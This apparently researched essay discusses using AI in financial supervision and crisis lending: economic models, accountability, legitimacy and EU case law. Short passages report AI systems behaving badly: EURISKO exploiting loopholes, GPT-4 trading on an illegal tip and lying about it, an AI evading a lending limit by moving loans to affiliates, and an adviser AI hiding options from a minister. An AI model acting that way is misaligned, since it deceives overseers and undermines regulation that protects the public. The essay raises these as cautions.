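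The 2025 article includes a mathematical model of how AI could change such a crisis. Each investor chooses whether to stay or to run, which means selling assets or withdrawing money. The system collapses if too large a share of investors get out. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if the system survives. A person who tries to run succeeds with probability *p*, because people are slow, while an AI always succeeds. If AI makes up a share *µ* of investors, a crisis occurs whenever the share of exits that the system can withstand is below

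*θ\** = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − *µ*)*p* + *µ*].

If *c*/*b* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with only human investors and 0.4 when half the investors are AI. A system that can withstand the exit of 35% of investors would therefore survive in the human market but collapse in the mixed one, even with identical finances. A supervisor's AI that had learned the threshold from the human market would miss the crisis. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result assumes that AI investors exit more reliably than humans. Still, the model gives a reason to distrust patterns from before investors adopted AI.

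### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about policy in 1976. People adapt their decisions to the rules in force, so a pattern may break down when the rules change. For example, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments tried to use this pattern, workers and firms changed how they set wages and prices, and inflation rose without a fall in unemployment. Charles Goodhart had similarly argued in 1974 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control.

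Bank capital rules illustrate both. Suppose supervisors notice that banks with more capital relative to their risks fail less often, so they set a minimum ratio. Banks then have a reason to swap ordinary business loans for assets that the official formula treats as safer than they are, which improves a bank's ratio without making it any safer. The ratio becomes a worse guide to which banks are weak, as Goodhart's law predicts. According to the Lucas critique, this happens because the banks' choice of assets depended on the rules and changed with them. Danielsson and Uthemann note that before the 2008 crisis, the reported capital of institutions that later failed gave no sign of trouble.

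An AI can partly escape the Lucas critique if its data contain past policy changes. Danielsson and Uthemann take this point from the economist Christopher Sims, who studied when purely statistical models can guide policy. If many countries have raised and lowered the countercyclical capital buffer, a neural network could learn how banks' lending usually responds. It could not learn this way how banks would respond to a tool that no authority has tried. Danielsson calls neural networks a "super VAR", after vector autoregression, a standard method that forecasts several economic series from their past values. The comparison implies that neural networks are more flexible than VARs but have the same limitation with untried policies.

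In their 2025 article, Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a way to collect some of the missing evidence. An authority's AI would ask banks' AI systems how they would respond to a planned intervention, add up the answers, report the combined effect back to them and ask again. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with financial firms, but Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could do it faster and with more rounds. The exercise might well reveal that ten banks all plan to sell the same bonds. It would be less reliable for predicting what banks would do if their survival were at stake, because a bank has good reason to reassure its supervisor and the bank's managers could override the AI.

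### EURISKO and the sunken ships

AI can also meet an objective in a way that nobody wanted. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, defeated all its human competitors in a naval war game. The rules allowed it to sink its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three consecutive wins to prevent a repeat, and eventually told Lenat that he and his program were no longer welcome. Lenat wrote that EURISKO had discovered "anomalies, fortuitous interactions among rules, unrealistic loopholes that hadn't been foreseen" rather than fundamental principles of fleet design.

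Danielsson and Uthemann point out that nobody has to tell a human admiral not to sink his own ships, and that his junior officers would probably stop him if he tried. But if an authority told an AI to reduce the number of banks above the lending limit, the AI could do so by advising banks to move the excess loans to related companies that don't file returns, which would leave the danger unchanged.

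EURISKO, a forty-year-old program that played a board game, is weak evidence about current AI. ChatGPT responds that admirals should not sink their own ships, but Danielsson and Uthemann note that it may have learned this from accounts of EURISKO. They also cite a more recent experiment with GPT-4, which the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics describes too. Researchers told the model to comply with securities laws and then gave it an illegal stock tip, and the model traded on the tip and lied about it.

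The organisers could try to close the gap in the rules that EURISKO exploited, but better-written rules would not have been enough to stop GPT-4, which broke a rule it had been given. The GPT-4 experiment concerned securities law, which is at the routine end of the table. It doesn't show how often newer models would do the same.

### Do people learn from crises any better?

VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* argues that the scarcity of past crises is a bigger problem for AI than for people, because AI relies far more on large amounts of data. People have no more crises to learn from than AI does, and Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that most senior officials make important crisis decisions only once in their careers. But people can also draw on history, law and ethics, and in a crisis they decide as a group whose members know different things and can often guess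 what the others want.

This is plausible, but the authors don't test it by giving officials and an AI the same crisis. They concede that people struggle with crises and that AI could help most there. Their argument gives authorities a reason not to assume that AI would do better than people, but it doesn't show that people do well.

Language models weaken the data argument further. Having only 44 crisis years limits a statistical model that learns from numerical series, but a language model is also trained on accounts of panics from earlier centuries, the laws that followed and the debates of the time. Danielsson and Uthemann list speeches, policy decisions and records of past crisis resolution as material for training an authority's AI. According to VoxEU's *How financial authorities can take advantage of artificial intelligence*, authorities could add specialist knowledge to a general-purpose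 model at a manageable cost, because the vendor has already paid for the most expensive training. Such a model might draw some of the historical comparisons that Danielsson and Uthemann credit to people.

In their 2025 article, Danielsson and Uthemann reply that historical data cannot contain the reactions of future politicians and regulators, who deliberately keep their intentions vague, change jobs and don't know what they will do until they see the circumstances. They add that no neural network can learn what is not in its data.

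A minister's human adviser, like an AI, has never seen the minister react to this particular crisis. The adviser guesses from similar situations and, more usefully, can ask the minister. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from being in the room with the minister. An authority could reduce that advantage by giving an AI the same information, although some people might share less if they knew a machine was recording them.

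Historical texts are also biased by hindsight. Writers looking back on a crisis pick out the signals that turned out to matter and ignore similar ones that led nowhere, so a model trained on their work may predict crises too often. Also, many books about the 2008 crisis still give the model only one crisis to learn from.

### What has changed since 2024

Danielsson and Uthemann, who last revised their account of AI's abilities in 2024, described the AI then available as reactive, with limited memory. They treated AI that understands how people think as a future development and expected it to be invaluable in resolving crises, partly because it might help with unclear objectives. METR has since measured rapid progress by AI agents on software tasks, but these are very different from negotiations between ministers.

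Such progress affects some criteria more than others. A better model might infer from a conversation what a minister is willing to accept, which would make the objectives clearer. It would still have the same few crises to learn from, and the authorities would still have to agree among themselves.

The authors still hold this position in the 2025 article, where they argue that AI is least reliable when the decision matters most, and that officials may give it such decisions because it did well on easy ones. They call this problem "AI wrong-way risk", after a term for cases in which a firm's exposure grows as the danger does. Danielsson repeated the argument in December 2025 and added that AI is not good at intuition. He relied on the same reasoning about scarce data rather than on tests of newer models, so it is unclear how much of the claim still holds.

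### Rare errors in routine supervision

The theory may also overstate how well AI suits routine work. Suppose an authority receives a million trade reports a year, of which 20 involve serious insider dealing. It has ample data on ordinary trades but very little on the ones it most needs to find. An AI that classified every report as innocent would be right 99.998% of the time but would miss all 20 cases.

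The consequences can be large. In the lending limit example, suppose one owner secretly controls five companies and each borrows exactly a quarter of the bank's capital. Every loan passes the check, but together they come to 125% of the bank's capital, so the bank could fail if the owner stopped paying.

Danielsson and Uthemann think market participants' reactions to control are rarely a problem in routine supervision. Their own example of capital rules suggests otherwise, because those rules apply to individual banks. Criminals also adapt to control. The table separates fraud, which has ample data, from crime, which has limited data, but a money-laundering check could go in either row.

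They address part of this problem. They recommend that an authority consult several AI systems on important questions and use different ones from the firms it supervises, because one AI's mistakes could spread through all of its work. They admit that the systems may disagree. They also want each system to report how accurate its recommendations are, including both false alarms and missed cases. That would help with the trade reports only if the authority measured accuracy on the 20 serious cases as well as on the million reports. An authority would probably learn more by applying the six questions to the most damaging mistake a task can produce than to the task as a whole.

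### Automatic lending in a fast crisis

The 2025 article recommends one form of full automation for crises, even though the six criteria favour people in that situation. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to compress crises from days or weeks into minutes or hours, which would leave officials no time to meet. They therefore want central banks to set up emergency lending that starts automatically when markets reach a trigger announced in advance.

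People would choose the objective and the trigger beforehand, which makes this less contradictory than it looks. Suppose a central bank promises to lend against certain bonds once their price has fallen by 10%. Carrying out that promise requires no learning or weighing of goals during the crisis. The promise might even prevent the crisis, since a trading AI that accounts for the lending would have little to gain from a strategy that is profitable only if prices fall by 20%.

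The Lucas critique applies to the promise too. Firms that count on the lending may buy more of the bonds or borrow more against them. Danielsson warns that a badly designed trigger would encourage such gaming. The central bank would have to predict those reactions when it set the 10%, with few past crises to learn from.

The six criteria also leave out how much time there is to decide. When the bank with the office loans fails on a Thursday, officials have a weekend to argue about who should bear the losses. But if prices collapse within twenty minutes, the choice may be between an automatic response and a human decision that comes too late.

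## Arguments over who should take the final decision

Most of the arguments for and against letting AI take the final decision come from Danielsson and Uthemann. In 2023 they wrote that letting AI decide how to resolve a crisis would be neither democratic nor sensible. But in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they proposed a central bank AI that could intervene in markets on its own. The ECB and Sheldon Mills want people to keep the final decision in supervision. Almost all of these arguments rest on reasoning rather than measurements.

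### Who answers for a mistake

An authority acts on behalf of society, so it must answer to courts and parliaments. When a human supervisor makes a serious mistake, the authority can retrain, dismiss or prosecute her. If a bank appeals, she can explain her reasoning and the authority can produce the guidelines it gave her, so a court can see whether the error came from her or from the guidelines.

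Danielsson and Uthemann argue that none of the ways authorities hold staff accountable work for an AI supervisor. The AI may be unable to explain its decision, and nobody can separate the decision from the guidelines behind it. The authority may also be unable to dismiss the AI, because an essential function would then stop. They conclude that authorities will need different rules for overseeing AI than for overseeing staff.

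People can still answer for software, even though these premises show that nobody can usefully punish it. Mills cites statements by the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot be defendants. Just as UK firms name executives who answer for parts of their business, an authority could name an official who answers for its AI and can suspend it. Software is easier to investigate than a supervisor's memory in one respect, because investigators can rerun a case with a single fact changed and see whether the result changes.

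Naming an official as responsible achieves little if she can't control the system, because she would be blamed for outcomes she couldn't prevent. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar problem at banks in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). When a bank's AI causes damage, it may be impossible to tell whether the bank, the vendor, an executive or the model's developers were responsible, and penalising the wrong one would weaken deterrence. The accountability argument therefore supports restricting delegation more than banning it. An authority should delegate a decision only if a named person can inspect the system, stop it and correct its mistakes.

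### Who may decide who loses money

The argument from political legitimacy, which Danielsson and Uthemann made in 2023, has three premises:

1. The worst crises force governments to change the law or set it aside.
2. Resolving such a crisis moves a lot of wealth. Many people lose, a few may gain, and someone will probably propose rescuing the rich.
3. Only elected politicians have a mandate for choices of this kind.

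If a failed bank has lost £10 billion more than its owners can cover, the government can make bondholders, large depositors or taxpayers pay. An AI might estimate the cost of each option better than any official, but it couldn't settle whether a retired couple with a large deposit should lose money before a pension fund that holds the bank's bonds.

Unlike most objections to AI, the objection that it has no mandate to redistribute wealth doesn't weaken as the technology improves, because better forecasts don't give anyone a mandate. But it applies only to decisions that redistribute wealth, not to checking whether a bank's quarterly return contains an error. It also rules out human regulators for those decisions, since they have no such mandate either. And politicians can make some of these choices in advance, for example by passing a law that fixes the order in which a failed bank's creditors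 take losses. Danielsson and Uthemann would probably reply that governments depart from such laws in the worst crises, so ministers must still be able to step in.

### One model for every bank

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that a single AI engine could repeat its mistake at every bank. Perhaps only one of an authority's many human supervisors would make a given mistake.

Suppose the 113 banking groups under direct ECB supervision all have the same weakness, and each supervisory team has a 5% chance of missing it. If the teams err independently, about six will miss it, and colleagues from other teams may well alert them. If every team instead relies on the same model, which has a 5% chance of missing the weakness, there is a 5% chance that all 113 teams miss it and a 95% chance that none do. The average number of misses is the same, but an authority can cope with six undetected problems much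 more easily than with 113.

Human teams are not really independent, though, because they use the same manuals and attend the same training. Before 2008, supervisors in many countries overlooked the same market. A shared model is also easier to fix, because one correction reaches every team.

Danielsson and Uthemann recommend consulting several engines as a remedy, but this works only if the engines fail in different ways. They also argue that competing engines often learn from similar data. Two engines may therefore agree only because they share a mistake. If they disagree, a person will probably have to choose between them.

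The same problem arises when an authority and its banks buy from the same vendor. If a bank unknowingly follows the vendor's model into a bad practice, an authority that consults the same model may see nothing wrong. For example, if the model overvalues office buildings, a bank that uses it to value loan collateral and a supervisor that uses it to check the bank's figures will arrive at the same inflated values. In his 2026 slides, Danielsson expects most institutions, public and private, to end up running the same few models. The only authority he names as an exception is the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a domestic model.

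This worry is hard to reconcile with his advice. In a February 2025 column for VoxEU, he told authorities to outsource critical AI functions to vendors. Danielsson and Uthemann's reason is that models an authority runs itself are easier to control but probably less capable than commercial ones. They would prefer vendors based in the authority's own country. That helps with confidentiality, but the blind spot remains if the banks use the same vendor, or if the vendor builds on the same underlying model as everyone else. The authority would at least need to know which models banks use, and Danielsson and Uthemann want it to track this for each division of a bank. For the office loans, it could also pay a surveyor to value a few of the buildings.

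### Gaming a predictable supervisor

Machado expects AI to make supervision more consistent, but consistency also makes a supervisor easier to game. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann had already listed "optimization against the system" among the ways AI could destabilise finance.

Banks already favour assets for which the rules require too little capital, and AI makes such gaps in the rules much easier to find. For example, the leverage ratio limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital, and Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that a bank's AI might find derivatives that have the same effect as borrowing but count for less. If the supervisor is also an AI that responds in the same way every time, the bank can learn exactly what the supervisor will allow. It could even run a thousand versions of a loan file through the vendor model that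 the authority uses until one passes, whereas no human supervisor would read that many.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest "constructive ambiguity" for the standard tasks that an authority might use to test banks' AI: the authority would deliberately leave the details of the tests vague. But banks find it hard to comply with criteria they can't see, or to appeal against them. An authority can avoid most of that difficulty by publishing the rules and keeping only its choice of what to check secret, as tax inspectors do. Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest simulating bad behaviour to find gaps in the rulebook.

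All of these defences would work whether a person or an AI took the final decision. Requiring a person to sign off adds little protection if that person sees only the version of the file that passed. The risk of gaming is therefore a better reason to make checks unpredictable than to require human approval.

### Does advice turn into a decision?

The obvious compromise is to let AI advise and have a person decide. Danielsson and Uthemann think this arrangement will not last, and they give several reasons:

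- Success on small tasks builds trust, so officials ask for advice on larger ones.
- Once the AI does all the monitoring and analysis, staff lose the ability to understand the system on their own, so they can no longer check the advice.
- The AI frames the options. It may offer one course of action that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous.
- Eventually so much depends on the AI that nobody dares to switch it off.

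In the example of the failing bank with the office loans, the AI offers the finance minister two plans on Saturday. The government can sell the bank to a rival with a £2 billion guarantee, or close it and risk runs at six other banks. The minister chooses the sale, as almost anyone would. The AI left out a third plan, in which bondholders absorb the £2 billion, because the plan scored just below the model's cut-off. The minister therefore took the final decision without seeing what may have been the best option.

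Danielsson and Uthemann admit that human advisers do this too. Governments can partly remedy it, for example by asking a rival department for its own list of options. An authority could likewise have a second team or a different AI draft options independently. It could also have staff work through a few cases each month without AI, to keep the skills they need to challenge it. These precautions take time and money, and an authority that bought AI to save both might well drop them after a few good years.

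The claim remains a prediction. Danielsson and Uthemann don't name any authority where advice has become a decision in this way. By their account, which they call anecdotal, authorities in 2024 used AI mostly for routine forecasting, basic analysis with language models and low-level data processing. Officials could hardly have handed crisis decisions to tools like these. Machado calls the loss of skills "a real risk" at the ECB but doesn't report that it has occurred.

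An authority could check whether this was happening by recording how often officials reject the AI's recommendations and whether that rate falls faster than the AI's errors do. It could also insert a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how often officials accept them. Experiments on over-reliance test only one step in the argument, whether people accept bad advice. They can't show whether an institution would lose its expertise over ten years.

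Even if human approval is bound to become a formality, that doesn't settle who should decide. An authority could restrict what AI may advise on, or it could automate the decision openly, with tests and safeguards designed for that. Danielsson and Uthemann have moved some way towards automation, mainly because they expect AI to make crises unfold faster.

### Crises that last minutes

Banks usually try to make money, but in a crisis they try to survive. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that when banks expect a crisis, the first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Because AI can sell faster than people can, they expect this race to shorten crises to minutes or hours. They add that competition will push people out of private firms' decisions, because firms that wait for human approval will lose to those that don't.

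They also expect banks' AI to take the authority's likely response into account. If the AI predicts that the central bank will act too slowly, it has a reason to sell when it would otherwise have held on. The central bank's slowness could therefore cause a crisis.

The weakest premise is the speed, which nobody has measured for AI. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the crash of 1987, when, by their account, trading algorithms helped to bring markets down by 23% in a day. The crash shows how fast automated selling can push down share prices, but it is weaker evidence of how fast large banks would fail, because banks can hold assets that trade slowly and their depositors are mostly people. Danielsson and Uthemann report that some banks now use AI extensively to manage their liquidity, but they don't give a number.

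Authorities could also slow the crisis down, as stock exchanges already do when they halt trading after large falls. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this would work against AI strategies that span many markets at once, because halting one market might leave a firm unable to complete the other half of a trade. This is a fair objection to halting a single market, but a weaker one to a coordinated halt across markets.

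Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, describes an AI "arms race" that the authorities "currently seem set to lose". The phrase combines two claims. The first, that authorities need AI to keep up with firms that use it, seems right when supervisors still work from PDF reports and periodic inspections. The second, that AI must therefore take the final decision, follows only when a person has no time to act. Resolving an insolvent bank involves contracts, courts and ministers, and would take days even if the run that caused it lasted an hour. The argument that AI must decide because people are too slow therefore applies mainly to emergency lending.

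### Links between the authority's AI and the banks' AI

Danielsson and Uthemann want direct links between authorities' AI systems and those of banks, so that an authority's AI can query banks' AI systems about their likely reactions. Banks would not have to share their underlying data. Supervisors of individual banks could use the links to check compliance or compare a bank's AI with regulatory standards. A central bank could use them to look for the point at which many banks would start selling together.

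For example, a central bank might ask ten banks' AI systems what they would do if a certain bond fell by 5%, and find that one would sell. At 8%, seven would sell, so the danger of widespread selling begins somewhere between the two. The central bank then asks again, this time promising to lend against the bond, and finds that only two would sell. It has learned roughly when to intervene and that lending would probably help.

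Banks might give reassuring answers, and the central bank's questions can also reveal its concerns. On a quiet day, a bank's AI could treat a question about falling bond prices as an exercise. During a sell-off, it might infer that the central bank was worried and sell before other banks did. Sending the same questions every day, regardless of market conditions, would hide that signal.

Mills also wants the FCA to prepare for its agents to communicate with firms' agents, but on more ordinary work such as requesting information and testing evidence. He recommends investing in agent identity, permissions, audit trails and procedures for escalating problems to people. He is undecided whether all firms should send data in a form that software can read, or the FCA should approve this kind of communication case by case.

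### Emergency lending without a committee

The idea of automatic lending dates back to at least 2024, when Naked Capitalism's *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, a reprint of a VoxEU column, listed lending facilities with preset triggers as one of four options for the authorities. In the fuller version of May 2025, Danielsson and Uthemann would open the facilities to banks and perhaps to other firms that are large in important markets. Borrowers might have to meet preset collateral requirements, and the central bank would lend less than the collateral was worth, a difference called a haircut.

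In the earlier example, a central bank promises to lend against certain bonds once their price has fallen by 10%. Suppose it also applies a haircut of 20%, and firms hold £50 billion of the bonds. A panic cuts their value to £45 billion, so the facility opens and the firms can borrow up to £36 billion instead of selling. The panic passes, the bonds recover to £49 billion and the firms repay their loans.

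A faulty price feed could cause a false alarm by showing a 10% fall that never took place. The resulting loans would probably lose little money, because few firms would borrow money they didn't need and those that did would have pledged good bonds. The main danger is that traders would see the facility open and assume something was wrong. Checking the price against a second source would prevent most of these false alarms.

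The more expensive false alarm occurs when the price falls for a good reason, such as serious trouble at the companies that issued the bonds. The trigger fires even though there is no panic to stop. The firms borrow £36 billion and the bonds end up worth £30 billion. If the firms then fail, the central bank loses £6 billion. A haircut of 40% would have avoided the loss, since the central bank would have lent only £27 billion, but it would also provide less help in a real panic. Waiting for a 20% fall would prevent some false alarms but could be too late, since a bank that held only these bonds and had capital of 10% would have no capital left after a 10% fall.

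This probably does not count as AI autonomy, since people fix the terms in advance and comparing a price with a number needs no AI. A parliament could even debate the trigger, the haircut and the list of eligible firms. When the rule is triggered, officials are observers in Mills's sense, but the system they observe has no discretion. The argument from legitimacy still applies to the £6 billion, because the rule can cost the public money on a day when no minister chose to spend it. A parliament could address this by capping the total in advance.

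In Danielsson and Uthemann's second kind of facility, a "strategic AI" trained with several authorities' data would watch for weaknesses building up. In a crisis, it would use the links to test possible interventions on the banks' systems, pick the best one and carry it out, either automatically or with a person supervising. This might include deciding who gets help. They think central banks will probably need both kinds of facility.

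The case for the strategic AI is much weaker than the case for the fixed trigger, because the strategic AI would have to choose well in the conditions where Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be least reliable. Simulated bank runs can test parts of the idea, but they include only the reactions their designers build in.

They also warn that requiring human approval in a fast crisis "may even be counterproductive". Suppose, for example, that a firm that keeps its bonds gains 2 if the central bank lends and loses 10 if it doesn't, while a firm that sells at once breaks even. Keeping the bonds pays only if the chance of lending is above 10/12, or about 83%. If officials approve such loans four times out of five, every firm sells, and the approval comes too late to prevent the damage. If the central bank instead promises to lend automatically, the chance rises to nearly 100%, so firms keep their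 bonds and may never need to borrow.

In this example, the harm comes from uncertainty, not from human involvement itself. A governor who publicly promised to lend, and whom everyone believed, would have the same effect. A person could also keep a veto for obvious errors, such as the faulty price feed, provided firms were confident she would use it for nothing else.

### How far the positions really differ

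Danielsson and Uthemann's position changed partly because they changed subject. In 2023 they wrote about resolving the worst crises, where someone has to allocate losses, and worried that AI would gain influence by stealth. By 2025 they were writing mostly about the speed of crises and about lending to stop them. The two positions are compatible, because a government could automate the lending and still leave ministers to allocate losses. The strategic AI fits less well with their 2023 position, because an intervention chosen in the middle of a crisis can easily move wealth from one group to another.

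Machado, of the ECB, says that supervision has "no well-defined target function to be optimised", so an AI could not find the best decision even with perfect data. He also refuses to hand public-interest judgements to systems whose outputs can't be explained. Danielsson thinks authorities should stop insisting on explainable models, but he is talking mainly about AI at private firms, while Machado is talking about the ECB's own tools. An authority could therefore accept a bank's opaque trading model and still insist that the software it uses to help set the bank's capital requirement be explainable.

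Mills accepts much of the argument about an arms race but still wants people to decide. He recommends that the FCA develop its own AI only to the level where a person approves its actions. People would take the decisions on intervention and enforcement, but the FCA would automate routine, lower-risk processes. He also reserves engagement with firms for people, except for communication between AI agents. If the FCA's agent requests records from a broker's agent, for example, perhaps nobody at either organisation will read the exchange.

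Mills and Machado both discuss supervision, where a decision can usually wait a few days, and neither addresses emergency lending that has to start within minutes. If a central bank applied Mills's standard to the 10% trigger, the accountable person would be whoever had set the threshold and the haircut. That person would have to defend the £6 billion loss despite having approved none of the loans.

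## Legal limits on automated decisions by supervisors

Machado and Mills want people to keep the final decision as a matter of policy. The law also limits what authorities can delegate, mostly through duties that lawmakers and courts created with human officials in mind. An authority that fines a bank, raises its capital requirement or withdraws its licence must have the legal power to do so. It must hear the bank, show it the file and give reasons, and a court can review the decision. These duties don't mention AI, but an authority that uses AI carelessly can breach them and lose in court even if its decision was sensible.

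### The ECB's duties to a bank

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) gives the ECB its supervisory powers. *Article 22 Due process for adopting supervisory decisions* (Better Regulation, 2013) requires the ECB to hear the bank before deciding, to rely only on objections that the bank has been able to comment on, and to state the reasons for its decision.

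As an exception, if the financial system faces significant damage, the ECB can adopt a provisional decision before hearing the bank, but it must then hear the bank as soon as possible. Someone with the power to decide must still take the provisional decision.

More detailed rules followed in 2014. Better Regulation's *Article 31 Right to be heard* (2014) normally gives the bank two weeks to comment in writing on the facts, objections and legal grounds behind a planned decision. Under Better Regulation's *Article 32 Access to files in an ECB supervisory procedure*, the file covers all documents the ECB obtained, produced or assembled, but the bank can't see confidential information. That can include the ECB's internal documents, so it is uncertain whether a bank could insist on seeing the output of an internal AI tool.

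The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has similar duties before it fines a firm, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Hearing of persons subject to proceedings* (2024).

### Who can hold the power to decide

The ECB's Governing Council can delegate lesser decisions to heads of unit, but it can't delegate them to anyone it chooses. In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's top court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks to an outside body, but not broad discretion. Although the case was about private-law bodies rather than software, it would give a bank a good argument if an authority let a vendor's model set the bank's capital requirement.

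Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. In the earlier example of a limit on loans to one borrower, a loan either exceeds a quarter of the bank's capital or it doesn't, so lawmakers could let software issue the notice. They could not do the same under section 35a for a decision on the size of a capital increase, which depends on judgement. The Act binds German authorities and not the ECB, but the distinction between decisions that require judgement and those that don't would be useful elsewhere.

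### One capital decision, step by step

Suppose the ECB plans to raise the additional capital requirement of the bank with the office loans from 2% to 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count more heavily than safe ones. If these assets total €40 billion, the bank would need another €200 million of capital.

The team first uses AI to search inspection reports, translate loan files and check the bank's arithmetic. This is the least risky use, because the law mostly leaves officials free to choose how they find evidence. If the AI misreads the share of empty offices and the wrong figure appears in the draft decision, the bank can correct it.

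A model then rates the bank's credit risk 4 on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (high). The team can safely use the score to decide what to investigate. Using it is risky if it affects the requirement and the draft doesn't explain why. Suppose the model gave the bank a 4 mainly because its loans resemble those of a bank that failed, but the draft criticises only its property valuations. The bank will defend its valuations, and the ECB will have relied on an objection that the bank never had a chance to answer.

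Suppose a bank responds to its supervisor with 80 pages of comments, and a language model reduces them to one page that leaves out a new valuation of the largest building. EU law requires an authority to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially, so the decision is vulnerable to legal challenge if officials read only the summary. It would be safer for the AI to sort the comments by topic and for an official to then read them all.

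A language model can also draft the reasons, provided they are the reasons the ECB relied on. Three fines that the ECB imposed on companies in the French group Crédit Agricole show how much detail the ECB may have to give. The companies had counted certain instruments as top-quality capital without permission. Agence Europe's *First General Court judgments on pecuniary penalties imposed by ECB* reports fines of €4.3 million, €300,000 and €200,000. The largest was 0.015% of turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 10%.

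The General Court of the European Union agreed that the Crédit Agricole companies had broken the rules but annulled their fines because the European Central Bank (ECB) had not explained them adequately (*The General Court delivers its first four judgments concerning decisions*, 2020). According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in *Crédit Agricole Secures Annulment of Sanctions Imposed by ECB*, the ECB had not explained how it calculated the fines, how serious it considered the breach or how much weight it gave to mitigating circumstances. It also had not stated the size of the bank, although it said that size had mattered. A model that produced a figure such as "2.5%" without showing its method would leave similar gaps.

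Publishing the formula may not be enough either. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks in the euro area, sets an annual target for contributions from banks and divides it among them. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court annulled the Board's 2021 decision for the French and German banks that had sued, because the Board had not properly explained how it set the target. By the same logic, the ECB might have to justify important settings in a scoring model, such as the office vacancy rate it treats as dangerous.

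Finally, the draft goes to the Supervisory Board and the Governing Council. Both have always relied on staff work, so using AI to prepare the papers doesn't by itself make the decision unlawful. But courts also check the substance. In 2018 the General Court annulled the ECB's refusal to let six French banks exclude certain savings-related assets from a borrowing limit. *The General Court annuls the decisions of the ECB* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) attributes the annulment to errors of law and manifest errors of assessment, which better drafting would not have fixed.

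To withdraw a bank's licence, the ECB must also show that withdrawal is proportionate. The Latvian bank PNB Banka raised both proportionality and the duty to give reasons when it challenged the loss of its licence (General Court of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court (Tenth Chamber)*, 2022). A model's estimate that a bank will probably fail doesn't show that a milder measure would be insufficient.

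### When a score counts as a decision

In a consumer credit case, the EU's top court rejected an argument similar to one an authority might make, that its AI only advises and an official decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor and said that lenders made the decisions.

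The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

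The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions of this kind, even if the person doesn't object, unless a contract requires them, the person has explicitly agreed to them, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*, the Court added in February 2025 that people must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge an automated credit assessment.

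The Court did not specify how much weight a lender must give a score before the score counts as a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. This makes the test awkward to apply, because the same score could count as a decision when one lender uses it but only as information when another does.

When assessors nearly always agree with a supervisor's software, they may be deferring to it, or the software may be right. Suppose the software rated candidates for bank boards red or green, and assessors rejected 97 of every 100 red candidates. That would seem to be "almost all cases", but the software may have flagged only people with fraud convictions, whom any assessor would reject. The supervisor could find out more by having assessors judge a sample of candidates before seeing the rating. The ECB's Heimdall is further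 from the legal limit on automated decisions because it highlights passages and doesn't rate candidates.

The rule protects only natural persons, so it covers bank managers, traders and customers but not banks themselves. National supervisors in the EU must follow the GDPR, while the ECB must follow a separate 2018 regulation with a very similar article. As a result, a candidate for a bank's board may have more protection against an automated score than a bank that must find €200 million because of one. The bank has to rely on its rights to be heard and to be given reasons. Its lawyers could ask a court to apply the SCHUFA reasoning by analogy, but the court would be free to refuse.

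### When an email counts as a decision

Banks have another way to challenge informal advice. In October 2024 the ECB team supervising Santander told the bank by email that it had to deduct certain tax assets of its Brazilian subsidiary, which represent future tax savings, from its capital. Santander had been counting them at a risk weight of 100%, which requires much less capital. If a bank must hold capital of 10% against such assets, €100 million of them ties up €10 million, whereas deducting them removes the whole €100 million from its capital.

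When Santander sued, the ECB replied that the email was informal and not binding. The General Court disagreed in an order of 17 March 2026, according to *When does an informal ECB communication become a challengeable act*, a PwC Legal client briefing by Michael Huertas. The email applied the rules to Santander's own assets and gave the ECB's definitive position. If Santander had ignored it, the ECB could have fined the bank without taking another decision first, and could have treated the breach as intentional. The order settles only that Santander may sue. The court had yet to rule on whether the ECB was right about the tax assets.

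Nothing in Huertas's account suggests that AI wrote the email. But an AI agent that answered banks' questions could easily send a similar one, and the ECB might then face a lawsuit over a decision that no official knew about. The ECB could argue that an agent has no authority to state its position. Santander's supervisory team did have authority to send such messages, and it had consulted other ECB experts. But a bank could hardly risk relying on that argument, and a note calling the message informal would not settle the question. A supervisory authority could avoid the problem by letting the agent answer general questions and having an official approve any message that applies a rule to a particular bank.

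### The United Kingdom and the United States

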